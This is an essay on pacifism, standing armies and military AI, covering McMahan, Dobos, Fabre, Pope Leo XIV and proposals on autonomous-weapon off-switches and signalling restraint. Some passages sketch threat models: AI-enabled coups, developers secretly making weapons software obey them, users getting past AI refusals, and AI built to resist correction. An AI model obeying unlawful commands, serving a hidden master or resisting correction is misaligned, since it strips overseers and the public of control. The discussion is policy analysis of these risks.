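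To rule out terrorism without appealing to intention, we need an extremely strong ban on killing the innocent, one that forbids killing ten people even to save 100 or perhaps 500. A ban that strong plausibly rules out modern war too. McMahan avoids this conclusion by holding that intention does matter, so that killing civilians deliberately is much harder to justify than killing them as a side effect. Readers who share his view of intention can easily avoid contingent pacifism. Those who reject it and find no substitute have to choose between pacifism and some tolerance of terrorism.

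McMahan also argues that such a strong ban gives the wrong answer in ordinary cases. In one such case, you see someone about to kill a stranger, and you can save the stranger only by killing the attacker. You are 99 per cent sure that the attacker is in the wrong, but he may be a victim fighting back. McMahan thinks it is permissible to intervene, and that the pacifist's ban would forbid it.

His figure is a little generous to the pacifist. Suppose killing an innocent person is fifty times as bad as failing to save one, which is roughly what refusing to kill ten people to save 500 implies. At 99 per cent confidence, the weighted risk is 0.01 × 50, or 0.5. That is less than the 0.99 chance of saving a life, so a pacifist who weighs risks this way could intervene. At 95 per cent, the weighted risk is 2.5, and the same pacifist would have to stand by. Few people would let a stranger die over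 a one-in-twenty doubt, so the objection still works.

McMahan's other comparison is with driving. Every car journey carries a tiny risk of killing a pedestrian, usually for something trivial, and no contingent pacifist he knows of thinks driving is wrong. If a trip to the cinema can justify a small risk to innocent people, he argues, then preventing mass killing can justify a larger one. This comparison is weaker than the rescue case because pedestrians also benefit from a system that allows driving, which gives them ambulances and cheap food, while civilians under bombardment often gain nothing from the risk a foreign army imposes on them.

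If McMahan is right, a just war is possible under modern conditions. He does not argue that just wars are common, and someone who accepts his whole argument could still agree with Caplan that governments rarely know enough to start one.

### Incoherence, rescue and the aggressor who keeps coming

The philosopher Jan Narveson argued in 1965 that pacifism contradicts itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he objected that pacifists treat life as an absolute good and then refuse to do what is necessary to defend it. This would be a contradiction if pacifists aimed to minimise killing in the world, but most of them follow a rule about their own conduct. Similarly, a judge who refuses to convict an innocent man, even to prevent a riot that would kill several people, does not contradict her respect for innocence. Narveson's charge of incoherence therefore fails, although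 the judge's decision may still be wrong.

The duty to defend other people is a harder objection. A pacifist may accept their own death, but when a pacifist government refuses to fight, people who never agreed to its principles may die. David Luban argues that human rights are worth fighting for, and that everyone has a duty to fight for them, including people whose own rights are safe. Pacifists reply that war is a poor way to protect rights because it violates so many of them. Some appeal to Thomas Nagel's idea that we should be able to justify what we do to someone by pointing to facts about that person. On this view, we can justify shooting a gunman by pointing to his attack, but it is much harder to justify to a child why we destroyed the building she was in.

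Barack Obama raised the remaining objection in his 2009 Nobel lecture, when he said that a nonviolent movement could not have halted Hitler's armies. Pacifists say that critics tend to compare war with doing nothing, when they should compare it with organised resistance, such as that of the unarmed Lithuanian civilians who turned back Soviet troops in 1990–91. How often such resistance succeeds is a question for historians, but it works partly by withdrawing cooperation from rulers, and Amodei fears that AI will let rulers manage without it. If he is right, AI would weaken pacifists' main alternative to war.

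### Fearing AI and rejecting war

Pacifists limit the means people may use, however great the danger, so someone can fear AI and still reject war. Such a person can, for example, campaign for treaties, inspections and safety laws, or refuse to build dangerous systems.

Pacifism also permits more forceful action than people might expect. Someone who objects only to war can support armed police who stop a terrorist from releasing a pathogen. McMahan notes that even very strict contingent pacifists might accept a war fought entirely at sea or in outer space, where no civilians would die. Sabotage, such as cutting the power to a data centre or corrupting a dangerous AI system's files, need not kill anybody, but the other state may respond by bombing, and a pacifist who cares about consequences has to weigh that risk.

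The two beliefs conflict when only deadly force can prevent the catastrophe. For example, a foreign laboratory might be about to lose control of a system that would kill everyone, and the host government might refuse to intervene. A missile strike would stop the project but kill the staff and some people living nearby.

An absolute pacifist has to let the laboratory carry on. In most wars, refusing to fight at least spares the civilians the bombs would have hit, but here those civilians die anyway. McMahan mentions the extreme view that it is wrong to kill an innocent person even when this is necessary to prevent that same person and others from being killed. Nagel's test usually helps pacifists, but here it counts against them, because we could tell the people near the laboratory that they would have died anyway. Absolute pacifism is still consistent with believing in the danger, but respect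 for the victims gives it very little support here.

A contingent pacifist can support the strike, because human extinction is vastly worse than the deaths of the people nearby. But this exception may justify a great deal of war. With about eight billion people alive, a war that reduced the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average. Caplan's five-to-one rule, which would have forbidden most of history's wars, would permit this one to kill almost 16 million innocent people. Even a hundred-to-one rule would permit it to kill nearly 800,000.

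Caplan's second premise is the best protection against this conclusion, because the government would have to know that war lowers the risk. An attack might instead lead the rival to hide its research and speed it up, or start a nuclear exchange. If the war is as likely to raise the risk by a point as to lower it by a point, its expected benefit is zero and the deaths are still certain. The imaginary laboratory makes the decision easy by removing this doubt, which no real government could do. Fear of AI therefore gives a contingent pacifist a reason to allow an exception, but only a weak reason to believe that any particular war qualifies.

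### Whether AI weapons strengthen the contingent case

AI weapons could weaken some of the arguments for contingent pacifism. If drones fought other drones far from cities, there would be few innocent deaths to object to. Robert Holmes argues that people who hold liberal-democratic values should oppose modern war because it involves conscripting people and ordering them to kill, but an army of machines would need far fewer conscripts. Anyone whose pacifism depends on how war treats soldiers would have to reconsider it.

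Armies are unlikely to fight only drone against drone for long, because a state that has lost its drones still has cities its enemy can threaten. Even if AI makes each war less deadly, it could make wars more frequent. If it halved the innocent deaths in an average war and tripled the number of wars, total innocent deaths would rise by half. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which will be larger.

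AI adds most to the pacifist argument that judgements of just cause are unreliable. McMahan holds soldiers responsible because each chooses to fight in a war that may be unjust, and some soldiers do refuse. Machines cannot doubt their government's cause, so replacing soldiers with them removes a check on leaders, although McMahan's own examples suggest that this check has always been weak.

### Religious and scientific voices

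Pope Leo XIV has made the most prominent religious statements on military AI. In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2026, he accused political and military leaders of shirking responsibility by delegating life-and-death decisions to machines, according to GMA News' *Pope Leo warns over use of AI in the military*. In the same message he called for an "unarmed" peace and criticised the enormous sums governments spend on rearming, according to Catholic World Report's *Pope Leo XIV warns against destructive spiral of autonomous weapons and escalation* (2025).

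In May, Pope Leo XIV told students at La Sapienza University in Rome that investment in AI and high-tech weapons was leading to a "spiral of annihilation", according to Fortune's *Pope Leo warns of spiral of annihilation* (2026). He also objected that European governments were raising defence spending at the expense of schools and hospitals, according to The Next Web's *Pope Leo XIV calls AI-directed warfare a “spiral of annihilation”* (2026). His position is the opposite of Amodei's advice to democracies.

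Leo's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, followed later that month. Gulf Today's *No AI algorithm can make war morally acceptable, says Pope Leo* (2026) reports that he presented it alongside AI experts, including a co-founder of Anthropic. In the extracts published by CCJR (2026), he says that just war theory "is now outdated" because people have too often used it to justify any kind of war.

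Leo makes this statement "without prejudice to the right to self-defense in the strictest sense", so it is not absolute pacifism. In a footnote, he recalls that Catholic teaching allows military defence under rigorous conditions, and warns against stretching that right to cover "preventive" attacks. His position is close to contingent pacifism, or to a very strict just war theory. It would allow a country to resist an invasion, but would be much harder to reconcile with bombing a foreign AI project that has not yet harmed anyone.

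Leo opposes autonomous weapons without exception. The American bishops' summary, *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (USCCB, 2026), quotes his view that it is "not permissible to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems". He reasons that moral judgement involves conscience and seeing the other person as a person, which calculation cannot replace. This argument would still apply if a machine made fewer mistakes than a soldier. He also argues that AI lowers the threshold for violence by making war quicker and more impersonal, a prediction that evidence could prove wrong.

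The Pope wants a chain of human responsibility for every use of force and an international framework to curb the arms race. Cusimano Love (2026), in *The Pope's Historic Encyclical*, stresses that he addresses citizens and AI builders as well as governments. The theme of his next World Day of Peace message includes "Disarming Technology, Serving Peace", according to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *World Day of Peace 2027*.

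Quakers have had a tradition of refusing war since the seventeenth century. A Quaker writer who counts reckless AI racing as a form of violence applies that tradition to laboratories as well as armies. On this view, the possibility that an enemy might build advanced AI first does not excuse the race, just as it would not excuse a war.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, left the United States for Canada in the 1980s, partly because he did not want to rely on Pentagon money for his research. He later became one of the best-known scientists warning that AI could escape human control. His example shows that someone can take AI risk very seriously and refuse military funding, but that choice was about his own work and tells us little about whether he thinks Canada should have an army.

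In Scientific American's *‘Longtermism’ Movement Misses the Importance of War*, the science writer John Horgan criticises the philosopher William MacAskill, a leader of longtermism, which holds that we should care about people who might live in the distant future. Horgan thinks MacAskill worries too much about AI taking over and too little about militarism, the belief that war is permanent and that nations must therefore keep armies. He points out that the world spends more than two trillion dollars a year preparing for war, and that the US military is a major funder of AI research. MacAskill recommends working on problems that are neglected and solvable, and Horgan argues that militarism is both.

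Horgan does not fear AI, so he does not show that pacifism is consistent with fearing it. He saw no signs that machines would become self-motivated any time soon, which was easier to believe when MacAskill's book came out in 2022. But his point about military funding matters more to people who do fear AI. If armed forces are paying for the research and competing with each other to use it, reducing the danger from AI may require reducing military competition.

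He is less convincing about how easily this could happen. He says that Vladimir Putin and Volodymyr Zelensky could agree to end the war in Ukraine today, but any agreement needs terms that both would accept, and an invaded country cannot get them just by wanting peace. He asks, but doesn't answer, how hostile nations could disarm without inviting a pre-emptive attack and whether they would need some minimal force against rogue states or violent, apocalyptic groups.

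## Whether a state should keep a standing military at all

Pacifists object to war itself, whereas the philosopher Ned Dobos accepts that some wars are just but questions whether states should keep permanent armed forces to fight them. He made this case in a 2020 book, *Ethics, Security, and the War-Machine*, and the journal *Ethics & International Affairs* ran a symposium on it the following year. His argument depends on the harm an army does to the society that keeps it. AI could change that harm, above all by letting a few people command a force that once needed thousands of soldiers.

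### Justice before war

Just war theory has traditionally covered when a state may go to war and how it may fight. The symposium's *Introduction* (2021) describes a neglected third subject, *jus ante bellum* (justice before war), which covers whether a state may prepare for war at all and, if so, how it should organise, train and equip its forces.

In Carnegie Council's *Is Militarization Essential for Security in 2022 and Beyond?*, a panel discussion, Dobos said that people who study the ethics of war tend to assume that if war is sometimes permissible, preparing for it must be too. He thinks this is a mistake and uses the example of torture to explain why. Most people would probably agree to torture a terrorist if that were certain to reveal a hidden bomb and save a million lives, but very few would want a Department of Torture with its own budget, buildings and suppliers. A permanent institution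 needs work even when there is no bomb, and it will probably find some.

In Oxford University Press' *Are militaries justified in existing?*, Dobos compares an army to a gun in the home. Many people who accept that you may shoot an intruder as a last resort to save your own life still oppose private gun ownership, because family members too often turn the gun on each other or themselves, stray bullets hit bystanders, and owners may use the gun when they shouldn't. Dobos thinks armies have the same faults. They sometimes overthrow their own governments, they almost always kill civilians when they fight, and governments that have paid for them look for chances to use them.

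One weakness of the comparison is that a householder without a gun is still protected by armed police, whereas no such force protects states. A small country might rely on an ally, but then the ally keeps the army and bears most of the burden. Dobos admits that differences between homes and states may undercut his analogy, but he uses it only to show that someone can oppose armies without opposing all war, and it does show that.

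### What an army costs besides money

Dobos first argues that armies morally harm their own soldiers. Most people feel a deep aversion to killing, and remorse afterwards even if they think they did the right thing. We normally regard these feelings as healthy and worry about people who lack them, but military training tries to suppress them. In his review *Ethics, Security, & the War-Machine*, Matthew Malcolm, a full-time member of the Australian military, compares the soldier to an emergency doctor who has learned not to freeze when cutting into a patient. The comparison fits soldiers who put their feelings aside in combat and recover them later, but not those who never recover them. Another difference is that a doctor cuts people in order to heal them.

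The second drawback is the risk of a coup. Dobos counts 232 successful military coups in 94 countries since 1950. Armed forces often live apart on their own bases, hold values that civilians don't share and learn skills that are hard to use elsewhere, all of which can lead officers to regard civilians as opponents. Coups have clearly been common, since 94 is nearly half the number of countries in the United Nations, but the total is much weaker evidence of the danger in a long-established democracy.

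Third, because of the security dilemma, an army may provoke the attack it is supposed to prevent. Dobos asks his audience to imagine a gathering where some guests are violent robbers and others are paranoid. A visible gun would deter the robbers but make the paranoid guests see you as a threat. Suppose the robbers have a 4 per cent chance of killing you if you are unarmed and 1 per cent if you carry a gun. The gun makes you safer only if it adds less than three percentage points to the danger from everyone else. Dobos thinks states face the same trade-off, and that nobody can say in general whether an army makes a state safer.

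Malcolm calls this the strongest part of the book, and thinks Australia should consider whether its own displays of readiness might be misread by an adversary. On the panel, the writer and war veteran Elliot Ackerman argued the opposite, saying that nothing he had seen provoked aggression as much as weakness, because other powers move into a vacuum. The political scientist Neta Crawford suggested a middle course. States would keep only the forces they need to defend their borders, and would start by giving up nuclear weapons that are useful only for a first strike. Dobos doubted that any country could make its defensive intentions obvious to everyone. A surface-to-air missile may be purely defensive, but most weapons can also be used to attack. Crawford's plan would still help if it made a country less frightening.

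Fourth, having an army tempts governments into unjust wars. Dobos argues that well-meaning leaders overestimate their chances of winning and their ability to limit casualties. They also give too little weight to the lives of enemy civilians, because they blame those civilians too much for the conflict. Without an army, leaders who make these mistakes can do little harm.

The last drawback of a standing military is the spread of military values into civilian life. Parkin (2020), in *The Morality of Militarization*, lists forcefulness, hierarchy, toughness and faith in force among these values, and reports Dobos's claim that they can damage policing, business and education. A review from the Independent Institute cites the celebration of the military at sporting events as another sign of this influence. Malcolm, who worked in education in Australia, Britain and Indonesia, thinks this is the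 weakest part of Dobos's book. Some of the evils Dobos describes are common in certain countries but relatively rare in others that also have permanent armies, so something else may be causing them. Malcolm is right about this, but the army could still be one cause among several.

### Why Dobos stops short of abolition

Parkin quotes Dobos as declining to reach "the strong conclusion that militaries are not justified in existing". Dobos wants to shift the burden of argument onto people who support standing armies. This restraint makes sense, because the size of every drawback on his list depends on the country. A state with nervous neighbours and a history of coups risks much more by keeping an army than a stable state with friendly neighbours.

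Whether a state should keep a standing military also depends on what could replace it. At the end of his book, Dobos considers a civilian defence system that would train the whole population to resist an invader by refusing to cooperate. Parkin argues that a government cannot honestly call war its last resort if it never prepared anything else. A country that spends nothing on civilian defence for thirty years will find that fighting is its only option when a crisis comes.

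Parkin thinks that states should not build or keep armies, but his argument depends on a further claim, close to contingent pacifism, that nobody can fight a modern war justly. He accepts that the costs of keeping an army don't establish his conclusion without that claim.

Finlay's symposium paper, *Deconstructing Nonviolence and the War-Machine*, criticises the idea that civilian defence could replace regular forces. Dobos supports this idea with research by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who found that civil resistance compared well with armed insurrection. But insurgents usually have far fewer weapons and less training than a regular army, so unarmed resisters might do better than insurgents and still do worse than an army against an invasion.

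### The duty to be able to protect others

The Oxford philosopher Cécile Fabre, in *War, Duties to Protect, and Military Abolitionism*, gives the symposium's fullest defence of a standing military. She starts from the idea that soldiers in a just war mostly defend other people, including fellow soldiers, fellow citizens and sometimes strangers abroad who face a massacre. She argues that if we have a duty to protect these people, and sometimes only force will do it, we have a duty to authorise force and provide the means.

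This duty can justify a permanent army only if it also applies in peacetime. Fabre draws on what the philosopher Chiara Cordelli calls a "prospective duty". Suppose a child is drowning in a pond and you are the only person there, but you can't swim. You have no duty to save the child. But if you could have foreseen the situation and could easily have learned to swim, you were wrong not to learn. Fabre thinks the same reasoning explains why societies owe people rescue services that are set up before anyone needs rescuing. If we can foresee that people will need military protection, and we couldn't provide it without a standing army, we should have one ready.

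The duty to prepare does not require people to take on excessive burdens or permit them to impose unreasonable ones on others. It is stronger when we are partly to blame for the danger. In Fabre's example, a government wrongly sells weapons to a dictatorship known for committing atrocities. Citizens who supported the sale or failed to oppose it can foresee that they may one day have to intervene, and they should accept greater burdens to be able to do so.

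AI could create this second kind of duty. If a country's companies recklessly build systems that endanger everyone, and its government lets them, its citizens owe the rest of the world more than bystanders do. That duty doesn't necessarily require an army, and stopping the reckless work would meet it better. Fabre treats preparing to make amends as something a state does when it won't change course or has overriding moral reasons not to.

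Fabre's argument also assumes that a state couldn't protect people later unless it had an army now. A reader commenting on Dobos's article likewise objected that it is too late to start training a professional army once an attack has begun. AI could weaken or strengthen this assumption. If military strength came to depend mostly on software and factory-made drones, a country might keep the factories and expertise in civilian hands and build a force only when it saw a war coming. But a cyberattack might come without warning, and if Amodei is right that a three-year lead in AI could be overwhelming, a country that started late might never catch up. The second possibility seems more dangerous, because a government that wrongly relied on having time to mobilise could not correct its mistake.

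### Who has to prove the case

Dobos wants supporters of armies to justify them, while Fabre puts the burden on people who want to abolish them. She thinks a country that has given up its means of protecting people owes an explanation, just as someone who can't swim and watches a child drown has to explain why they never learned, at least when everybody knew that the pond was dangerous.

Her example makes this look easier than it is, because swimming lessons don't hurt anybody, whereas armies kill bystanders and sometimes seize power. If learning to swim carried a risk that you would later drown another child, that child's parents would also deserve an explanation. Fabre allows for this by limiting the burdens that may be imposed on other people. Neither side is right by default, so the answer depends on how large those burdens are in a particular country.

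Fabre answers four of Dobos's five costs. She agrees that the harm to soldiers is more than anyone can reasonably demand of another person. She thinks this rules out forcing unwilling people into combat units, but still allows a volunteer army if the state checks that recruits can really consent and later helps them recover their aversion to killing. She also agrees with Dobos that no such programmes exist. She is therefore defending a kind of army that no country yet has, and every existing army would have to change to meet her conditions.

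She replies that the danger of coups varies between countries. In France and Spain, civilian leaders brought rebellious soldiers under control, and citizens there now react to any sign that the army might interfere. Countries like these have less reason to disband their forces, but the danger should count very heavily in coup-prone ones. She also suspects that the risk of provoking an attack is low for stable Western democracies, and says Dobos acknowledges this.

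Unjust wars are the hardest problem for her, because she accepts Dobos's conclusion that we should assume any war we are tempted to fight is unjust in some way. If keeping an army were as likely to wrongfully harm innocent people as abolishing it would be to leave others unprotected, she would choose abolition, because killing someone is worse than failing to save them. But an army that could be expected to kill 1,000 people wrongfully and save 20,000 might be worth keeping, and it would pass Caplan's five-to-one test. When the people at risk from the army are also the people it would rescue, she suggests asking what they would probably agree to.

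Nobody has reliable figures for any of this, and Fabre admits that her points don't settle the matter. But they do show that abolishing armies would also harm people. She notes that some of the main contributors to United Nations peacekeeping are among the world's most militarised or conflict-prone countries. If these countries disbanded their armies, the UN would have fewer soldiers to protect civilians elsewhere.

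### Coups without soldiers

A coup needs people to drive the tanks, surround the parliament and arrest the ministers, and any of them may refuse. When French generals in Algiers rebelled against de Gaulle's government in April 1961, the revolt collapsed within days, partly because many conscripts would not follow them.

In an AI-enabled coup, AI does work that plotters would otherwise need soldiers or officials to do. Amodei gives the example of a fully automated drone army that obeys unlawful orders that professionally trained people would be more likely to object to.

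A plot is harder to carry out when it needs more people. Suppose it needs twenty commanders, each of whom is 90 per cent likely to go along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty agree is about 12 per cent. If the plot needs only two commanders, the chance is 81 per cent. Real officers watch one another and tend to join whichever side seems to be winning, so the true difference may be smaller. But a plotter who needs fewer people also has fewer chances of being reported before the plot begins.

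Human soldiers are an unreliable safeguard against coups. All 232 coups on Dobos's list succeeded with soldiers' help, or at least without enough resistance from them, so automation would remove a check that has often failed. But nobody can count the coups that were never attempted because the plotters expected their troops to refuse. The safeguard is probably more effective in countries where soldiers have a strong tradition of obeying the law, and these are the democracies that Amodei wants to arm.

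Automation also changes who is dangerous. Dobos worries mainly about officers who turn against a civilian government. In an automated force, the danger could come from a president or prime minister who already has the legal right to give orders and no longer needs officers to pass them on. It could also come from the engineers who write and update the software, if they secretly made it obey them. Amodei thinks neither governments nor companies, including those in his own industry, can safely have full control of AI this capable.

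This weakens Fabre's answer on coups more than anything Dobos wrote. She relies on institutions and habits that keep soldiers out of politics. One of her examples is the 2020 American presidential election, when senior officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, repeatedly said that the armed forces had no role in elections. She saw the need for this reassurance as a warning, but the officers could give it because they commanded people who would listen to them. If the president controlled the machines directly, a general's statement would matter much less.

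### An off-switch and a ban at home

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei proposes that autonomous weapons, and especially the systems that coordinate them, should have to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers instead of blindly following commands. A legal review panel or the courts could control an off-switch, or developers could train the systems to recognise and respond to legitimate authority, or both. He also wants to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, ideally by the police as well as the army.

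An off-switch works only if a judge can use it without help from the people the judge is trying to stop. If the order has to pass through the defence ministry, a minister who is part of the plot can ignore it. The judge therefore needs a separate line to the machines, but an enemy might find that line and use it in the middle of a war, so armed forces have good reason to resist it. Requiring several judges in different places to act together would make the switch harder for an enemy to misuse, but also slower and easier for a plotter to block.

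Making autonomous weapons stop working inside a country's own borders would also prevent their use against an invader there. Amodei gives defending Ukraine against Russia as a legitimate use of these weapons, and Ukraine is fighting largely on its own territory. The rule therefore has to depend on whom the weapons attack, and Amodei objects to their use "against Americans". A government planning to seize power could get around this by calling its opponents foreign agents, so someone outside the government has to be able to reject that claim.

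Machines trained to refuse unlawful orders could, in principle, do so more reliably than soldiers, because a machine has no family to threaten and no career to lose. But in the most dangerous cases, such as a disputed election, people disagree about who the legitimate authority is, and a machine would need some way to decide before the courts had ruled. A weapon that decides for itself which orders to obey also brings back the problem of loss of control. And whoever can train a system can usually retrain it, so inspectors would need to be able to check that nobody has changed the software.

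The domestic ban on autonomous weapons will not deter someone who is willing to overthrow the constitution, but it may still make preparations for a coup easier to notice. If the police have no such weapons and the army never uses them inside the country in peacetime, seeing them on the streets would alarm people, as seeing tanks does now. People who were already used to armed police drones might not realise that a coup had begun until it was over.

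A state could also address Amodei's main concern about a drone army, which The Decoder sums up as too few "fingers on the button", by requiring officers in several separate commands to approve any large use of automated force. This would put back some of the people who might refuse, but it would slow the force down. By the same arithmetic as for the twenty commanders, even five or six independent approvals should help considerably, because six people who are each 90 per cent likely to agree will all agree only about 53 per cent of the time.

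Fabre allows a state to train people to kill only if it also sets up programmes to undo the damage. Her reasoning suggests that a state may automate its army only after it has protected itself against the new kind of coup.

### Costs that AI might lower

Of the harms a standing military causes, AI would most clearly reduce the harm to soldiers. Dobos told the Carnegie Council panel that drone pilots sometimes suffer post-traumatic stress and moral injury from what they see on their screens, and that replacing them with AI would remove this harm. Replacing soldiers with AI would also remove much of the problem of consent that Fabre raises, since a force with few recruits doesn't have to persuade thousands of teenagers to train to kill.

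Dobos thinks this benefit may worsen the fourth drawback he lists, because governments are more likely to fight wars whose effects nobody at home feels. Ackerman's example was American drone strikes in Pakistan's tribal areas, which the United States used more because secrecy and the absence of pilots on board made them easy to continue. He also said that an all-volunteer army and borrowed money already hide the burden of war from most Americans. If he is right, soldiers' suffering has restrained their leaders. It would be perverse to preserve that suffering for this reason, but a country that removes it needs another restraint, such as a mandatory legislative vote before each use of force.

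AI might also correct some of the errors that lead to unjust wars. A good forecasting system could estimate that an invasion has a 40 per cent chance of success when the generals say 80. This would help only if the developers had not trained the system to please its users and the leader listened, and overconfident leaders have ignored good human advice before.

The effect on civilian life is harder to predict. A small, highly automated force would expose fewer young people to military training and might have less influence on the rest of society. But fewer civilians would know anyone who served, and Dobos thinks such separation makes coups more likely. Military equipment would also pass easily into civilian hands. Ackerman described a small drone made by Shield AI that can enter and map a building so that soldiers don't have to go in first. It could save lives, but defence officials told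 him the same software could run swarms of drones in the air and at sea, and police could probably use it too.

AI would probably make the problem of provocation worse. Satellites can count tanks at a border, but they can't show what a data centre will be used for, so states, like the paranoid guests in Dobos's example, would have less information and more reason to be afraid.

The danger of a coup gives abolitionists their strongest new argument, but abolishing the army would not remove that danger. A country without an army still has a police force, and its government could buy drones for the police. A company or a small group might also get such weapons, and the country would have no soldiers to send against them. The danger comes from force that needs very few people, so it is a better reason to keep people in the army than to disband it. But a country will find it hard to keep people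 in its army if its rivals automate theirs and its own soldiers can no longer keep up.

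## Keeping an army but forgoing some capabilities

A country that keeps people in command of its weapons while its rivals automate theirs deliberately gives up a military advantage. Some people who fear AI but reject pacifism think this is the right choice. They would keep an army to defend the country but forgo the capabilities that are more dangerous than useful.

Because of the security dilemma, a weapon can make its owner less safe. Suppose a country has a 1 per cent chance of fighting a war that would kill ten million of its people, or 100,000 expected deaths. An AI system that tracked the enemy's nuclear submarines might halve the deaths in such a war. But if the enemy's fear of losing its deterrent tripled the chance of war, expected deaths would rise to 150,000. The country would be safer without the system, even if the enemy gave up nothing in return. If the system raised the chance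 of war only to 1.5 per cent, expected deaths would fall to 75,000 and the country should build it.

Armed restraint therefore depends on estimates, and people who favour it will disagree about particular weapons. Other states must also be able to see the restraint. The country in this example gains nothing by giving up the system if its enemy believes it has secretly built one.

### Why a rival might attack first

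In *Demonstrating Restraint*, AI policy researchers Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. They call the worst case "trampling": using a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival. A government that expected this might start a preventive war while it still could, and might accept a risk of nuclear escalation to survive.

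Patell and Guest are not sure that such an advantage is possible, but a frightened government might act anyway. It might not be reassured that private companies, not the Pentagon, are building the technology. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. Analysts disagree widely about how likely a preventive war is, and some at RAND think it improbable. Even without a war, fear could push a government that is behind into reckless AI development, which would make loss of control more likely.

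Under this kind of restraint, the United States could go on building the most capable AI systems in the world but would give up one use of them. That seems compatible with Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies with a commanding lead, and it might make the lead less frightening. But Amodei also wants democratic intelligence services to weaken autocracies from inside. The Chinese government could reasonably see that as a threat to its survival, so a serious policy of restraint would probably have to drop that part of his plan.

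The case for reassuring adversaries rests on American safety, so it holds even if, as some Americans would object, the United States owes them no reassurance. A war with a near-equal would be terrible for the United States even if it won. For the same reason, American leaders during the Cold War sometimes designed their nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

### Making a promise expensive to break

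Rivals learn little from a promise that any state could make without sacrifice. Political scientists instead study costly signals, which burden the state that sends them, and distinguish four kinds by when the burden falls and whether the state's later behaviour changes it.

| Signal | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A president publicly promises to respect other countries' sovereignty and would lose trust by breaking the promise |
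| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | A government mobilises troops during a crisis |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | A government pays each year to maintain a nuclear base in an ally's territory |
| Reducible cost | Now, but later conduct can recover some of it | A government builds bomb shelters, which repay part of their cost if war comes |

Apart from the president's promise, these examples show that a state is willing to fight. It is harder for a state to show that it will hold back when it may be about to become overwhelmingly strong. Penalties that matter today may mean little to a country that AI has made far richer and more powerful, and the disapproval of other governments matters less once it no longer needs them. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. They also describe a type-shift problem, in which a state's intentions change. Elections replace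 leaders, and officials who sincerely promised restraint may think differently once their country could dominate others.

They test the four signals in a simple game. One state is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It sends a signal, and its rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival does not attack, the first state gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it.

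Suppose an aggressive state would gain 100 by dominating its rival and lose 30 through damage to its reputation if it broke a promise of restraint. It would make the promise, wait, and then break it for a net gain of 70. The promise reassures the rival only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain. Ordinary damage to a state's reputation is probably much smaller than that, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit.

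Sunk costs are even worse signals of restraint. Suppose a preventive war would cost each side 20. A restrained state, which gains nothing from domination, would pay up to 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive state would pay up to 120, because it would avoid the war and also win the prize of 100. The aggressive state would pay any price the restrained one would, so the rival learns nothing from the payment. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

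A reducible cost, which the state recovers only by behaving well, has better prospects. The United States could keep a large number of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely for ordinary work. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. Nobody would have to set a date for returning the chips, after which an aggressive government would be free to attack. But the deposit would have to be enormous to outweigh the gains from domination, and a sufficiently powerful America might take the chips back by force. It would then have to strike the host and the rival at the same time, which is harder than striking the rival alone.

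No state has handed over anything like this as a guarantee of good behaviour, and Patell and Guest do not expect the United States to do so soon. But the idea of a deposit shows that a rival would need something an American president would lose by attacking and could not easily replace.

### Making an attack impossible

More ambitiously, a state could make trampling impossible, or at least very difficult. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. Developers might remove an AI system's ability to design decisive weapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks, or train it to refuse such work no matter who asks. Engineers might also build weapons that can fire only after an enemy has attacked.

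The technical obstacles are severe. Nobody can yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and users often find ways around a developer's limits. A system that declined to design weapons could still make scientific discoveries that lead to them, or help build a successor without that limit. Developers could try to make each system pass its limits on to the next, but that would require AI whose goals people cannot change. Many researchers think preventing loss of control depends on being able to correct AI systems, so this guarantee might reduce the fear of conquest but make a worse accident more likely.

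Some narrower limits look more practical. A missile that disables itself on entering a particular rival's airspace only has to determine its location, whereas one that fires only in self-defence has to detect whether an attack has begun, and both sides would have reasons to feed it false data. The rival would still need to be sure that the owner had no unrestricted missiles.

The United States could make several modest changes. Companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how a developer wants its AI to behave. Some companies already limit their military work, but a rival would want to know whether the government could override those limits. Congress could also demand a say before any first strike, though the law would need careful drafting. A bill introduced in 2014 covered combat operations that involved members of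 the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an AI-enabled first strike might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. The law would also need to address covert action, because a president can currently withhold some operations from most members of the intelligence committees.

None of these measures would be enough alone, and several could backfire. If the Pentagon announced new oversight of weapons derived from AI, a rival might conclude that such weapons were nearly ready.

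### Certain and uncertain leads

Patell and Guest accept that the measures they describe would probably not completely reassure rivals who were sure that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it against them. But they think real governments are unlikely to be so sure. Rivals may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States will be the country to get it, or that an American president would use it to destroy them.

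The probabilities attached to these doubts multiply together. In the game, a rival that would lose 100 by being trampled and 20 by fighting now holds back if it puts the chance of being trampled at 20 per cent or less. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70 per cent chance that America would get it in that case, and an 80 per cent chance that America would then use it. The overall risk is 28 per cent, so the rival attacks. If American restraint cut the chance of use to 50 per cent, the risk would be 17.5 per cent and the rival would wait. But if the rival were certain that a decisive advantage was possible and that America would get it, restraint would have to cut the chance of use to 20 per cent.

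Restraint also needs to last only until the situation changes. A rival that expects to catch up in five years wants to know it will be safe for those five years, which is easier to promise than permanent good behaviour.

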